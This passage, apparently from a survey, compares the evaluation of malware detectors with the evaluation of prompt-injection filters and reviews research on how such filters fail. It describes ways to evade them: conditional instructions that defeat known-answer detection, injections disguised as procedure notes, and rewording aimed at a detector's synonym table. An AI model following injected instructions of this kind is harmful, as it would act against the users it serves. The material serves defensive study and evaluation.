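Machine learning seemed to offer a way to detect new malware without waiting for an analyst to write a rule. By 2018, researchers had published classifiers for Android malware with F₁ scores of up to 0.99. The F₁ score, 2PR / (P + R), combines precision P and detection rate R, and reaches 1 only if the classifier makes no errors. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argues that two mistakes in experimental design had commonly inflated such results.

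They call one of them spatial bias, which arises when the mix of harmless and malicious apps in the training or test data is unrealistic. F₁ depends on precision, which depends on the base rate. Suppose a classifier detects 95 percent of malicious apps and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones.

| Share of test apps that are malicious | Precision | F₁ score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 0.96 |
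| 10% | 84% | 0.89 |
| 1% | 32% | 0.48 |

The classifier is the same in every row, so a researcher could nearly double its score by adding malware to the test.

Temporal bias arises when researchers split several years of apps into training and test sets without regard to date. The classifier may then train on apps from 2016 and be tested on apps from 2014, so that it has already learned from later versions of the malware it is supposed to detect, which no real product could do. In a realistic test, the classifier trains only on apps that existed by a certain date and is tested on later ones.

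Pendlebury and colleagues built tools that enforce these conditions and used them to evaluate three published classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. They also examined remedies for the decline in performance over time, such as active learning, in which the classifier selects uncertain examples for a person to label. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that a classifier may not perform consistently over time even with retraining. A single average can hide this, so the tools also let researchers measure performance over a particular period, such as the next three months.

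### False alarms in 2026

AV-Comparatives tested 20 consumer products in March 2026 with 10,000 malicious files. It scanned each file with and without an internet connection, then ran any file that a product hadn't detected. Six of the products reached a similar level of protection in very different ways.

| Product | Detected by scan, offline | Detected by scan, online | Stopped before, during or after running | False alarms |
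|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 99.97% | 2 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 3 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 99.09% | 8 |
| McAfee | 86.1% | 99.2% | 99.97% | 14 |
| F-Secure | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.98% | 19 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 54 |
| Average of all 20 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 99.79% | 14 |

F-Secure let two malicious files infect the computer and Kaspersky let through three, but F-Secure raised 17 more false alarms. AV-Comparatives gave F-Secure the lower award. The published results don't include the number of harmless files tested, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate or estimate how often a typical user would see a false alarm.

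Behavior monitors caused only some of these errors. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) lists the name each product gave to the supposed threat, taken mostly from logs of scans done before the program ran. The names of both Kaspersky false alarms begin with "HEUR", for heuristic, and 52 of Panda's 54 are labeled "Suspicious". Five of Avast's nine are listed as "Blocked", which means that the product stopped the program while or after it ran, or that the laboratory found no clear name. Scanners that use general rules to recognize new malware can therefore make the same kind of error as a behavior monitor.

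Different products also make some of the same errors. Fifteen of the 20 flagged a harmless software package that AV-Comparatives calls Thinkgrinder. Some products share a detection engine, which explains part of the agreement. The laboratory also complains that some companies defend a false alarm by saying that other companies' products detect the same file, so one product's mistake can appear to confirm another's. Other companies argue that the software was too new or had too few users. The laboratory rejects this defense because the rule that flags a rare program may later flag a common one.

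### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released an update to Falcon's behavioral rules. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the update was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. The company withdrew it at 05:27, but the update had already crashed more than eight million devices worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

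The error began with a template that CrowdStrike had introduced in February. It allowed engineers to write rules for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes and other channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The template had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied values for only 20. This caused no trouble at first, because every rule had a wildcard in the last field, so the sensor did not read a value there.

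One of the new rules specified a pattern for field 21. When the sensor tried to compare that pattern with the missing value, it read memory beyond the end of its list. An ordinary program that makes this mistake may only crash itself, but the sensor was running in the kernel, so it crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had tested the template, but all 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the last field. A separate program that checked each update before release wrongly assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. The company also released the update without a staged rollout, a practice it adopted later. Ten days after the outage, about 99 percent as many Windows sensors were online as before the update.

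The CrowdStrike sensor crashed before it could decide whether anything was malicious, so the outage wasn't a false alarm. Signatures aren't necessarily safer, since antivirus companies also send them out in frequent updates, and a scanner that mishandles those updates in the kernel could fail in the same way. The outage does show that behavior monitoring still requires rapid updates. CrowdStrike keeps its behavioral rules in separate data files so that it can respond to new attacks without changing the sensor's code.

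CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and made the sensor check the length of the list. It also began releasing new rules to successively larger groups of computers and gave customers more control over when they received them. A gradual release limits the damage from a faulty rule, including one that causes a surge of false alarms, but computers in the last group wait longer for protection against a new attack.

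### Why products still use signatures

A scanner can identify a known malicious file before it runs. It can also check a file that the user never intends to run, such as one they are about to forward to a colleague. A behavior monitor cannot assess that file because it only observes programs as they run.

In the March test, online scans detected an average of 96.8 percent of the malicious files. Later defenses, including behavior monitoring, reduced the share that infected the computer to 0.21 percent. For Kaspersky, about 220 of the 10,000 files got past the scans, and three of those caused an infection. Scanning thus left the monitor far fewer programs to handle, and the monitor could still stop most of those the scanner missed.

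These figures are imperfect evidence of how well signatures work. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting files at the beginning of February and ran the test in early March, so companies had about a month to analyze even the newest files. The scans also used heuristics and information from the companies' servers, so the detection rates don't measure signatures alone. But the laboratory made the test harder by removing some older files that every product had detected.

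Known attacks also remain common. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks on a zero-day flaw rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000 after the flaw became public. Most attacks on such a flaw may therefore come after companies can write signatures for it. A signature can also cover more than one file; one Symantec detection matched 127 different files that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Paint.

Companies can also make signatures harder to study by keeping some of them on company servers. Malware authors then can't inspect the complete list on their own computers, which AV-Comparatives says slows their response to new rules. But a product may detect much less without an internet connection. Panda's detection rate, for example, fell from 88.2 percent online to 56.1 percent offline.

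## Filters that read text for injected instructions (2022–2026)

Like antivirus companies before them, developers of injection filters began with lists of known attacks. In many of the first prompt injections, in 2022, attackers planted text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. A filter could search for that wording, but attackers could easily change it. Later filters compare text with stored attacks, labeled examples or the task the model is supposed to do. Some examine the model's internal calculations as it reads the text.

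### Phrase lists and stored attacks

A phrase list usually consists of regular expressions, the type of pattern CrowdStrike's engineers use in their behavioral rules. One expression can cover several verbs or any amount of spacing between two words, but it misses any paraphrase or translation its author didn't foresee.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, measured how much such a list misses. He tested prompt-shield, his own open-source filter, with only its regular expressions switched on, against 8,276 attacks from three academic collections that he hadn't used to write the patterns. It detected 64, 55 and 85 percent of the attacks in the three collections. The patterns caught about 92 percent of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35 to 45 percent of subtler injections without such wording. Nobody had rewritten these attacks to avoid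 his patterns, so a determined attacker would probably get past them more often.

Other filters keep a store of past attacks and measure how similar a new text is to each one. They typically convert every text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. This can catch a paraphrase of a stored attack, but not a kind of attack that is missing from the store.

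Munirathinam also compared texts by a method biologists use for genetic sequences. It lines up the words of a new text with those of a known attack, allows for extra words and gives partial credit for synonyms. On one public data set, this raised the F₁ score from 0.033 to 0.378 without any new false alarms among 56 harmless texts. On 339 harmless prompts chosen because they contain words typical of attacks, false alarms rose from 3 to 13. He then used knowledge of the method's synonym table to rewrite 20 attacks, and the detector, which had caught 19 of the originals, caught none of the rewritten versions.

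### Trained classifiers

Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a classifier released in 2025, comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters. Parameters are the numbers that the developer adjusts during training until example attacks tend to score high and harmless examples low.

Once trained, the classifier no longer needs its training examples, so it can recognize wordings that appear in none of them. But nobody can correct a mistake by deleting one entry, as they could with a phrase list. Classifiers also tend to flag legitimate questions about prompt injection, which share much of their vocabulary with attacks, and they do worse on inputs unlike their training data.

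### Comparing tasks instead of wording

In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) built a filter on the argument that attackers can vary their wording almost without limit, but an injection always adds a task that nobody authorized. For example, however an attacker words the sentence in Emma's calendar, it has to ask for an email that she didn't request.

PromptSleuth uses a separate language model to summarize the permitted task and every task it finds in the input, each in two to five words. The model then labels each task in the input as related or unrelated to the permitted one. If the permitted task is "email management", for example, "reply to email" is related and "send API token" (a token is a password that programs use) is unrelated. The filter raises an alarm if it finds an unrelated task. Because it compares content with a permission rule instead of with known attacks, it can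 in principle detect a new family of attacks.

The filter's results depended on the model that wrote the summaries. On Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini missed about 0.1 percent of attacks but flagged 14.5 percent of harmless inputs, partly because it mistook passages in the data for tasks. GPT-5-mini reduced both error rates to less than 0.1 percent, but took an average of 13.6 seconds to respond, compared with 1.8 seconds for GPT-4.1-mini. On AgentDojo, the filter with GPT-5-mini missed 3.4 percent of attacks and flagged 2.4 percent of harmless inputs. At that false-positive rate, a filter that checked all 18 tool outputs of a long task would interrupt about 35 percent of such tasks, assuming its errors were independent.

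A summary of a few words also leaves out details that can distinguish an attack from a legitimate task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request for the cheapest hotel and an injected request for the most expensive one, both of which are hotel bookings. If Emma's assistant has permission to manage her email, "send email" looks acceptable even when the recipient is the attacker. A more precise statement of the permitted task helps, but someone has to write it.

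PromptSleuth's summarizing model must also read the hostile text and could follow instructions in it. Wang and colleagues keep the text in a separate part of the prompt and tell the model to treat it as data. This relies on the model distinguishing instructions from data, which language models can't do reliably. Their benchmark consists of attacks written in advance, so it doesn't measure how PromptSleuth would perform against text designed to mislead the summarizer.

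### Whether the model will obey

A company that runs an open model can also observe the model's calculations while it reads. Within the model, components called attention heads determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next step. Each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the text. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, add up the weight I that a head gives to the developer's instructions and the weight D that it gives to the data, and calculate

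ρ = I / (I + D)

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. If a head gives 0.3 to the instructions and 0.1 to the data, ρ is 0.75. If an injected instruction reverses the two weights, ρ falls to 0.25.

Qin and colleagues use these ratios to train two simple classifiers, called probes. One estimates whether the data contains an injection. The other, trained on past attacks that succeeded or failed, estimates whether the model will follow it. BASIS refuses an input only if both estimates pass their thresholds. This check runs before the model writes anything.

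BASIS distinguishes between the presence of an injection and its success, because a model ignores many injections and completes the user's task correctly. One test inserted 500 injections into texts that Qwen3-8B had to classify by sentiment. With weakly worded instructions from the developer, the model obeyed 178 injections and ignored 322. Filters that looked only for an injection refused between 89 and 100 percent of the 322 harmless inputs. BASIS refused about 40 of them and let through 8 of the 178 successful attacks. With the most strongly worded instructions, the model ignored all 500 injections, so a filter that refused every injection would have blocked 500 tasks without preventing any successful attacks.

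Such refusals resemble the "benign triggers" that Alahmadi and colleagues found in security operations centers, cases where a tool correctly detects something that requires no action. A company may still want to record the attempt, and letting the input through carries some risk because the prediction can be wrong.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five ways of reading a model's internal activity. They used 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and 1,000 harmless inputs. The scores below give the chance that a randomly chosen attack ranks above a randomly chosen harmless input, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

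| Method | What it measures | Qwen, obeyed attacks | Qwen, ignored attacks | Gemma, obeyed attacks | Gemma, ignored attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Traces of an injection at the end of the prompt | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| J-Lens | Attack-related concepts that the model could put into words | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention drawn away from the trusted instruction | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
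| Role Confusion | How much the untrusted text resembles a system instruction inside the model | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Exposure probe | Signs, just before the answer, that the model has read an injection | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting attacks that failed than attacks that succeeded. Blatant injections probably leave a clearer trace in the model than subtle ones but are also less likely to influence it. A developer who tested PIShield mainly on failed attacks would therefore overestimate how well it protects against successful ones.

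Gupta and Tembey, who work for the security company Operant AI, tested only two models of similar size with one prompt format, and they adapted the five methods to fit that format. They acknowledge that wording or length might explain some of the differences. The choice of attacks also has a large effect on the results. Attention Tracker separated attacks from harmless inputs perfectly in Qin and colleagues' tests on six models, but its overall scores in Gupta and Tembey's tests were only 0.79 and 0.71.

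### An antivirus service for prompts

Attackers will look for inputs that pass a filter, whatever it measures. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025), Swanda, Chang and colleagues conclude that a developer should put less effort into building the best possible filter and more into updating it quickly. At Cisco, they built a service modeled on how antivirus companies collect new malware and send out signatures.

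Every night, the service collects research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports from the previous 24 hours. It gives each item a priority from 0 to 5:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

T is the priority of the attack technique, M the priority of the affected models, S the credibility of the source and E the ease of carrying out the attack. For example, a preprint might describe an important technique (T = 5) that works on widely used models (M = 4) and is easy to use (E = 4), but come from a source with low credibility (S = 2). The preprint's priority is then (5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 3, or about 3.7. For items above a threshold, a language model drafts a report and an analyst corrects it.

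If the attack has recognizable wording, the analyst writes a rule in YARA, a pattern language that malware researchers developed for classifying samples. The team tests the rule on a collection of prompts to check that it doesn't block legitimate use, then releases it. Meanwhile, a program applies the new technique to many harmful requests to produce examples for retraining the classifier. The rule provides protection until the retrained classifier is ready.

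Retraining is also risky because a new version of a classifier can block inputs that the old one accepted. Swanda and colleagues therefore run new versions alongside the current one before relying on them, and keep old versions so they can switch back. CrowdStrike caused an outage in 2024 when it sent an update to all its customers at once.

The service can do little for the first victims of an attack family that criminals discover and keep secret. Swanda and colleagues write that no known method can prevent such attacks. The service's analysts need an example of the attack, just as antivirus analysts needed a sample of a virus. They review what the filter caught and missed in customers' traffic, but a missed injection may leave no obvious sign. Emma's assistant could send the email the attacker wanted and still give her a correct summary of her appointments.

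Potential victims are more likely to be protected if a researcher publishes the technique before attackers use it, because the service can then generate training examples from the description. Polygraph's worm signatures, by contrast, required samples of the worm itself.

A YARA rule protects later victims less than an antivirus signature, which can match every copy of a file. The rule works well against people who copy a published template, but attackers who apply the same idea in their own words may go undetected until the company retrains its classifier, and possibly afterward.

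### Giving a model a secret to repeat

Generic decryption ran a polymorphic virus in an emulator to expose its constant body. The closest counterpart for prompt injection is known-answer detection, which Yohei Nakajima suggested on Twitter in 2022. The filter tells a language model to repeat a random key, such as DGDSGNH, and ignore the suspect text that follows. If the key is missing from the reply, the filter flags the text as containing an instruction that diverted the model. This model has no tools, so it can follow an injection without causing harm.

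An ordinary model makes an unreliable detector. DataSentinel, a 2025 version of the method, therefore trains its detection model to be especially easy to divert. It achieved nearly perfect results on existing attacks.

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in the method itself. The random key is impossible to guess, but it appears in the same prompt as the attacker's text. An attacker can therefore write an instruction that tells the model to repeat the key if the prompt contains a request to do so, and otherwise to carry out the attacker's task. The detection model returns the key, so the filter passes the text. The model that does the user's work has no key to repeat, so it carries out the attack.

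They distinguish two ways in which the filter can miss an injection. Let ε₁ be the probability that the detection model ignores the injected instruction and repeats the key as the defender intended. Let ε₂ be the probability that it obeys the injected instruction, which tells it to repeat the key. The false-negative rate, the share of attacks that the filter misses, is then

ε₁ + ε₂

Training the model to follow injected instructions reduces ε₁ but increases ε₂. In a separate test with 500 random keys, the trained model followed the injected instruction and returned the key in 94.8 percent of cases.

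The next table compares DataSentinel with its unmodified base model. The ranges cover seven types of injected task, such as spam detection and grammar correction.

| Detection model | Harmless inputs flagged | Existing attacks missed | Conditional attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Mistral-7B | 79–100% | 0.8–8.5% | 4.5–11.7% |
| DataSentinel | 0–1% | 0% | 46.5–98.7% |

DataSentinel missed an average of 87 percent of the conditional attacks. Choudhary and colleagues emphasize that the unmodified model missed far fewer. But that model flagged nearly everything, including most harmless text, which made it unusable as a filter. The training made the method practical against existing attacks but also easy to defeat for anyone who knew how it worked.

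Known-answer detection also fails when the detection model resists injections. Qin and colleagues found that it did no better than guessing on three Qwen3 models, because the models returned the key whether or not the text contained an attack. It separated attacks from clean text almost perfectly on Gemma2-2B and Mistral-Nemo, which injections easily diverted. The researchers conclude that the method measures how susceptible the model is to injections, not whether the text contains one.

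### Where the emulator comparison breaks

The conditional attack has a precedent, because some viruses also evaded emulators by behaving differently inside them. But generic decryption had two advantages that known-answer detection lacks.

A scanner could match the virus's constant body with a signature. A paraphrased injection has no constant body, because a model can act on the instruction in whatever words the attacker chose. Running it never produces a standard version to match, and in this respect it is more like a metamorphic virus. The filter can only observe an effect, the missing key, and an attacker who knows about the test can prevent that effect.

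The other advantage was that a separate program searched the emulated memory and decided whether the file was infected. The virus could hide from the search, but it didn't produce the result. In known-answer detection, the result depends on the model's reply, which the suspect text influences.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that hiding the test's wording wouldn't solve this. A request to repeat a key differs from a real task, so an attacker can write text that makes the model behave differently in the two cases without knowing the exact test. They suggest that a detection model should judge the text without following it, which would make it an ordinary classifier again.

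### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

Most developers of these defenses had tested them on fixed sets of attacks or with general-purpose attack programs. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against attackers who could study each one and revise their attempts. Some of the defenses were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

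Their automated attacks all repeat a loop. A program proposes some candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best ones to produce the next candidates. They used three versions:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for successful ones.
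- Search methods keep a population of attacks, and a language model produces variations of the most promising.

They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to find attacks by hand. For each defense, they chose the automated method they considered most likely to work.

| Approach | Defense | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adding instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% for each |
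| Adding instructions or markers to the prompt | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training the model on known attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% for each |
| Filtering text with a separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
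| Running a hidden test | DataSentinel | Every case tested |
| Running a hidden test | MELON | 76–95% |

The defenses had looked much stronger against fixed attacks. MetaSecAlign, for example, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo's standard attacks. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures can't be used to rank the defenses, because they didn't test them all with the same benchmarks and attack methods.

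MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's task in the second run with a harmless request to summarize the tool outputs. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON flags the call as the result of an injection. The search attack succeeded in 76 percent of cases without information about MELON. With information about how MELON worked, the attack found a conditional instruction that behaved differently in the second run, and its success rate rose to 95 percent.

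Many of the injections that passed the filters looked like ordinary office text, such as a note about a company procedure that the assistant had to complete first. They did not mention earlier instructions or ask for anything obviously harmful. A stricter threshold would have flagged many legitimate notes of the same kind. These attacks resemble mimicry attacks on system-call monitors, except that Wagner and Soto's attacker needed an approximate copy of the profile, while the search program only had to submit texts and observe the results.

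In the automated tests on filters, the attacking program was told whether each attempt raised an alarm and given the filter's confidence score. A real attacker seldom sees that score, and a company might notice thousands of failed attempts. Nasr and colleagues also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defense could be defeated, not how much computing power that would take. Their success rates therefore don't predict how often a filter would fail in daily use.

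The competition provides some evidence that attackers can succeed with limited information and feedback. Its participants did so in every scenario, and found 123 successful injections in the strictest filter setting. On a selected group of scenarios that both attempted, the search program succeeded in 69 percent, while the participants as a group succeeded in all of them. But a company faces each attacker separately, and a success by one of 500 people doesn't show that a typical attacker would succeed.

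Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defense, because filters are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. They don't accept a high score on a fixed test as evidence of security. They also don't think their own attacks should become the standard, because a developer could then tune a defense to those attacks.

### Tests since October 2025

Some later tests use adaptive attacks from the start. One version of *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, starts with an injection from a web page. If the agent ignores it, a program revises the text based on the agent's response. The program favors strategies that have come closest to the goal, but gives extra weight to those it has tried less often, to avoid repeating variations of the same attack. Testing of BASIS against adaptive attacks is still incomplete. Qin and colleagues report that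 it remained effective when attackers could see its scores, but their adaptive attacks were automated, and Nasr and colleagues found people more effective than automated methods.

Researchers disagree about whether several filters together are much harder to defeat than one. Munirathinam argues that attackers find it harder to evade several unrelated detectors at once. One of his detectors looks for a change of writing style within a document and ignores short texts. When he shortened 20 attacks, that detector missed all of them, but his full set of detectors caught all 20. However, he had designed the attacks to evade only that detector. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also defeated combinations of filters.

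One type of text filter has held up against an adaptive attacker, but it does not search for injected instructions. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense setups against a language model that developed attacks over hundreds of rounds to make other models reveal secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary program code, which inspected each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

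The defender in that test knew the secrets and could search for them however the attacker had worded the request. A signature is more reliable when it describes what the defender wants to protect, because the attacker can't choose a different secret. The check would be less useful for Emma's assistant, where the harm is an unrequested email that might contain nothing secret. A defense against such an email has to check the action itself. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing defenses of this kind as severely as Nasr and colleagues tested filters, with attackers who know the rules the agent must follow.

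## How injection filters do on inputs unlike their training data (2025–2026)

Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who study a filter can usually defeat it. Filters also fail when nobody is trying to evade them. A classifier learns from a particular collection of attacks and harmless text, and the text an agent reads may look quite different. Sommer and Paxson warned of a similar mismatch in network monitors, whose training data never covered every kind of normal traffic. Researchers have since measured the effect of this mismatch on injection filters, in both missed attacks and false alarms.

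### Replaying an agent's tool calls

Liu tested fifteen filters on the tool outputs of simulated agents. The filters included widely downloaded injection classifiers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and several filters released in 2026 for use with agents.

To count false alarms, Liu collected tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo lists the correct tool calls for each of its tasks, and Liu ran these calls without a language model in an environment with no injections. This gave 339 outputs from 97 tasks.

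Liu then planted an attack everywhere AgentDojo allows one and ran the same calls again. Any output that differed from the clean run contained an injection. In Emma's case, the calendar lookup would return the same three appointments both times, with the attacker's sentence added in the second run. An earlier attempt to label the outputs by searching for the attack's exact text had failed because AgentDojo inserts line breaks when it formats long text. As a result, the search labeled every output containing the fake user message as harmless.

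Liu also used τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Replaying its 675 tasks gave another 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no attacks, so Liu took 62 instructions from the InjecAgent collection and added them to product names, which online marketplace sellers could write. For comparison, Liu included BIPIA, a benchmark that plants attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. Developers often cite BIPIA scores as evidence that a filter detects indirect injections.

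### One filter, three benchmarks

The table shows seven of the fifteen filters. The false-alarm columns use each filter's default threshold. For the detection columns, Liu reset each filter's threshold on each benchmark so that the filter flagged 1 percent of that benchmark's harmless text.

| Filter | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench |
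|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

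A company that chose its filter by BIPIA score would have picked PIGuard, which caught 95.1 percent of the injections in that benchmark but only 2.1 percent of those in AgentDojo. Many harmless AgentDojo outputs scored so high that a threshold that let 99 percent of them through also let through nearly all the attacks. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1 percent of the AgentDojo injections but also flagged 20 percent of the harmless outputs.

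Liu compared the filters' rankings on different benchmarks using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the number of filter pairs ranked in the same order on both benchmarks, minus the number ranked in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. For detection, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. With fifteen filters, even 0.28 is too low to rule out chance.

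False-positive rates were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. A company can therefore learn something about a filter's false-positive rate by testing it on another agent's tool outputs, but much less by testing it on ordinary text. For example, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5 percent of web pages and 1.2 percent of business emails, but 30.1 percent of AgentDojo's clean outputs, enough to block 69 percent of the tasks.

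All the attacks came from fixed collections, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper limits. Filters would catch fewer attacks adapted to them. The false-positive rates don't depend on the attacker.

### Training on the attack or on its surroundings

PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could check how much of it came from the benchmarks. It contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs (emails, tables and code answers), some with planted attacks and some without. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and none of the test attacks appeared in PIGuard's data. But both halves came from the same source, and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of document. PIGuard had therefore been trained on inputs very similar to those in the test, and its detection rate fell only from 97.9 to 95.1 percent when the test was limited to unseen attacks.

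PIGuard's training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts, without the tool output that would surround them in an agent. This allowed Liu to separate the effect of training on an attack's words from the effect of training on its surroundings. In τ-bench, all 62 instructions appeared inside product names. PIGuard detected 52.1 percent of the outputs that carried an instruction from its training data and 55.8 percent of those that carried one of the other nine. With only nine unseen instructions, this small difference means little, but a large benefit from training on the attacks would probably have shown up.

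A signature scanner that stored the 53 instructions as strings would have flagged every output that contained one intact, whatever text surrounded it. A trained classifier scores the whole input, so unfamiliar surrounding text can change the score even if the attack itself is familiar.

Horizon-Labs was the best filter on both agent benchmarks, though it was not trained on their attacks. Its developers published the script that assembles its training data. Liu searched five of the public data sets the script uses and found no attack text from AgentDojo, InjecAgent or BIPIA, but did find other injections planted in documents and in the formatted records that tools return. Horizon-Labs was therefore trained on inputs with the same form as the test inputs, while PIGuard was trained on some of the same attacks in a different form.

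Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs matters more than the attack strings. The PIGuard comparison supports this fairly directly, but the other evidence is weaker. Only two filters had enough published training data to audit, and the searches found only exact copies. The form of the training inputs also can't explain every result in the table. Sheltron's developers trained it on agent inputs, but it caught only 20.1 percent of AgentDojo's injections, while Prompt Guard 2, whose documentation mentions no such training, caught more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks.

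Some of the variation comes from differences between the attacks. AgentDojo's attacks openly address the model, much like the direct injections in older training collections. Prismor, which its developers trained on two collections of prompts, caught most of the AgentDojo attacks but few of the InjecAgent instructions placed in τ-bench's product names. According to Liu, those instructions don't resemble direct injections.

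Formatting also affected false alarms. AgentDojo returns records in which each value has a label, such as "date" or "sender". When Liu removed the labels and left the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0 to 6.7 percent, with almost no change in detection. Sheltron accepts a tag for the source of a text. Changing the tag from "other" to "tool result" reduced its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6 to 4.4 percent. These changes are easy to make, but they weren't enough to fix an unsuitable filter. Even without the labels, PIGuard caught only 3 percent of AgentDojo's injections at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

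### What counts as an injection

Benchmarks differ partly in what they require a filter to flag. Some BIPIA attacks ask the model to do a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93 percent of these, and the next-best filter caught 39 percent. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) left out BIPIA requests such as recommending a book, on the grounds that a filter is arguably right to let them through. A filter's low BIPIA score may therefore reflect a narrower definition of an attack than the one BIPIA uses.

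Knowing the user's request should help a filter, since an instruction can be suspicious in one task and normal in another. Liu gave two general-purpose language models the request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The models caught 54 to 78 percent of the injections on the agent benchmarks, at a 1 percent false-positive rate. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, was trained on data from before AgentDojo's release, so it couldn't have memorized that benchmark's attacks. The other, Qwen2.5-7B, caught only 1 percent of the BIPIA attacks that change how the assistant answers the user's own question, for example by reversing the text. Liu's question was about unrequested actions and tasks, so a different wording might have caught more of these attacks.

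### Wrong with near certainty

Other tests found the same gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of language models, using 18 collections of attacks and harmless prompts. When the training and test examples came from the same collections, one probe had a 0.996 probability of ranking a random attack above a random harmless prompt. When Fomin left a collection out of training and tested on it, the probability fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points.

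Part of the reason is that eleven of the collections contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe can get the right answer by recognizing the collection. It might learn that anything formatted like Enron's archived emails is harmless. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which collection a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6 percent of the time. Several standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their data sets didn't close the gap.

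Liu reset each filter's threshold for every benchmark. Biswas chose one threshold per filter, set to give a 1 percent false-positive rate on a collection of direct prompts, and kept that threshold when testing other kinds of attack. The three filters then missed from 1 to 97 percent of attacks, depending on the filter and the attacks.

The filters also scored the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless. If a filter assigns an input a probability p of being an attack, its confidence that the input is harmless is 1 − p. Averaged over the missed attacks, this confidence was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test. Sending inputs with middling scores to a person would therefore have caught few of these attacks.

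The usual check on such scores, called calibration error, can hide the problem. It groups inputs by score and compares each group's average score with its share of attacks. On one set of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, a version of Prompt Guard 2 had a low calibration error of 0.06 overall, but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The attacks made up only 7 percent of the inputs, so even scores that were almost completely wrong hardly affected the overall figure. In general, m confidently missed attacks among N inputs can add at most m/N to the error, so the check reveals less about attacks when they are rarer.

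Biswas also ran the injections against two small open models to see which ones worked. The filters had let through most of the injections that the models followed.

### Harmless questions about security

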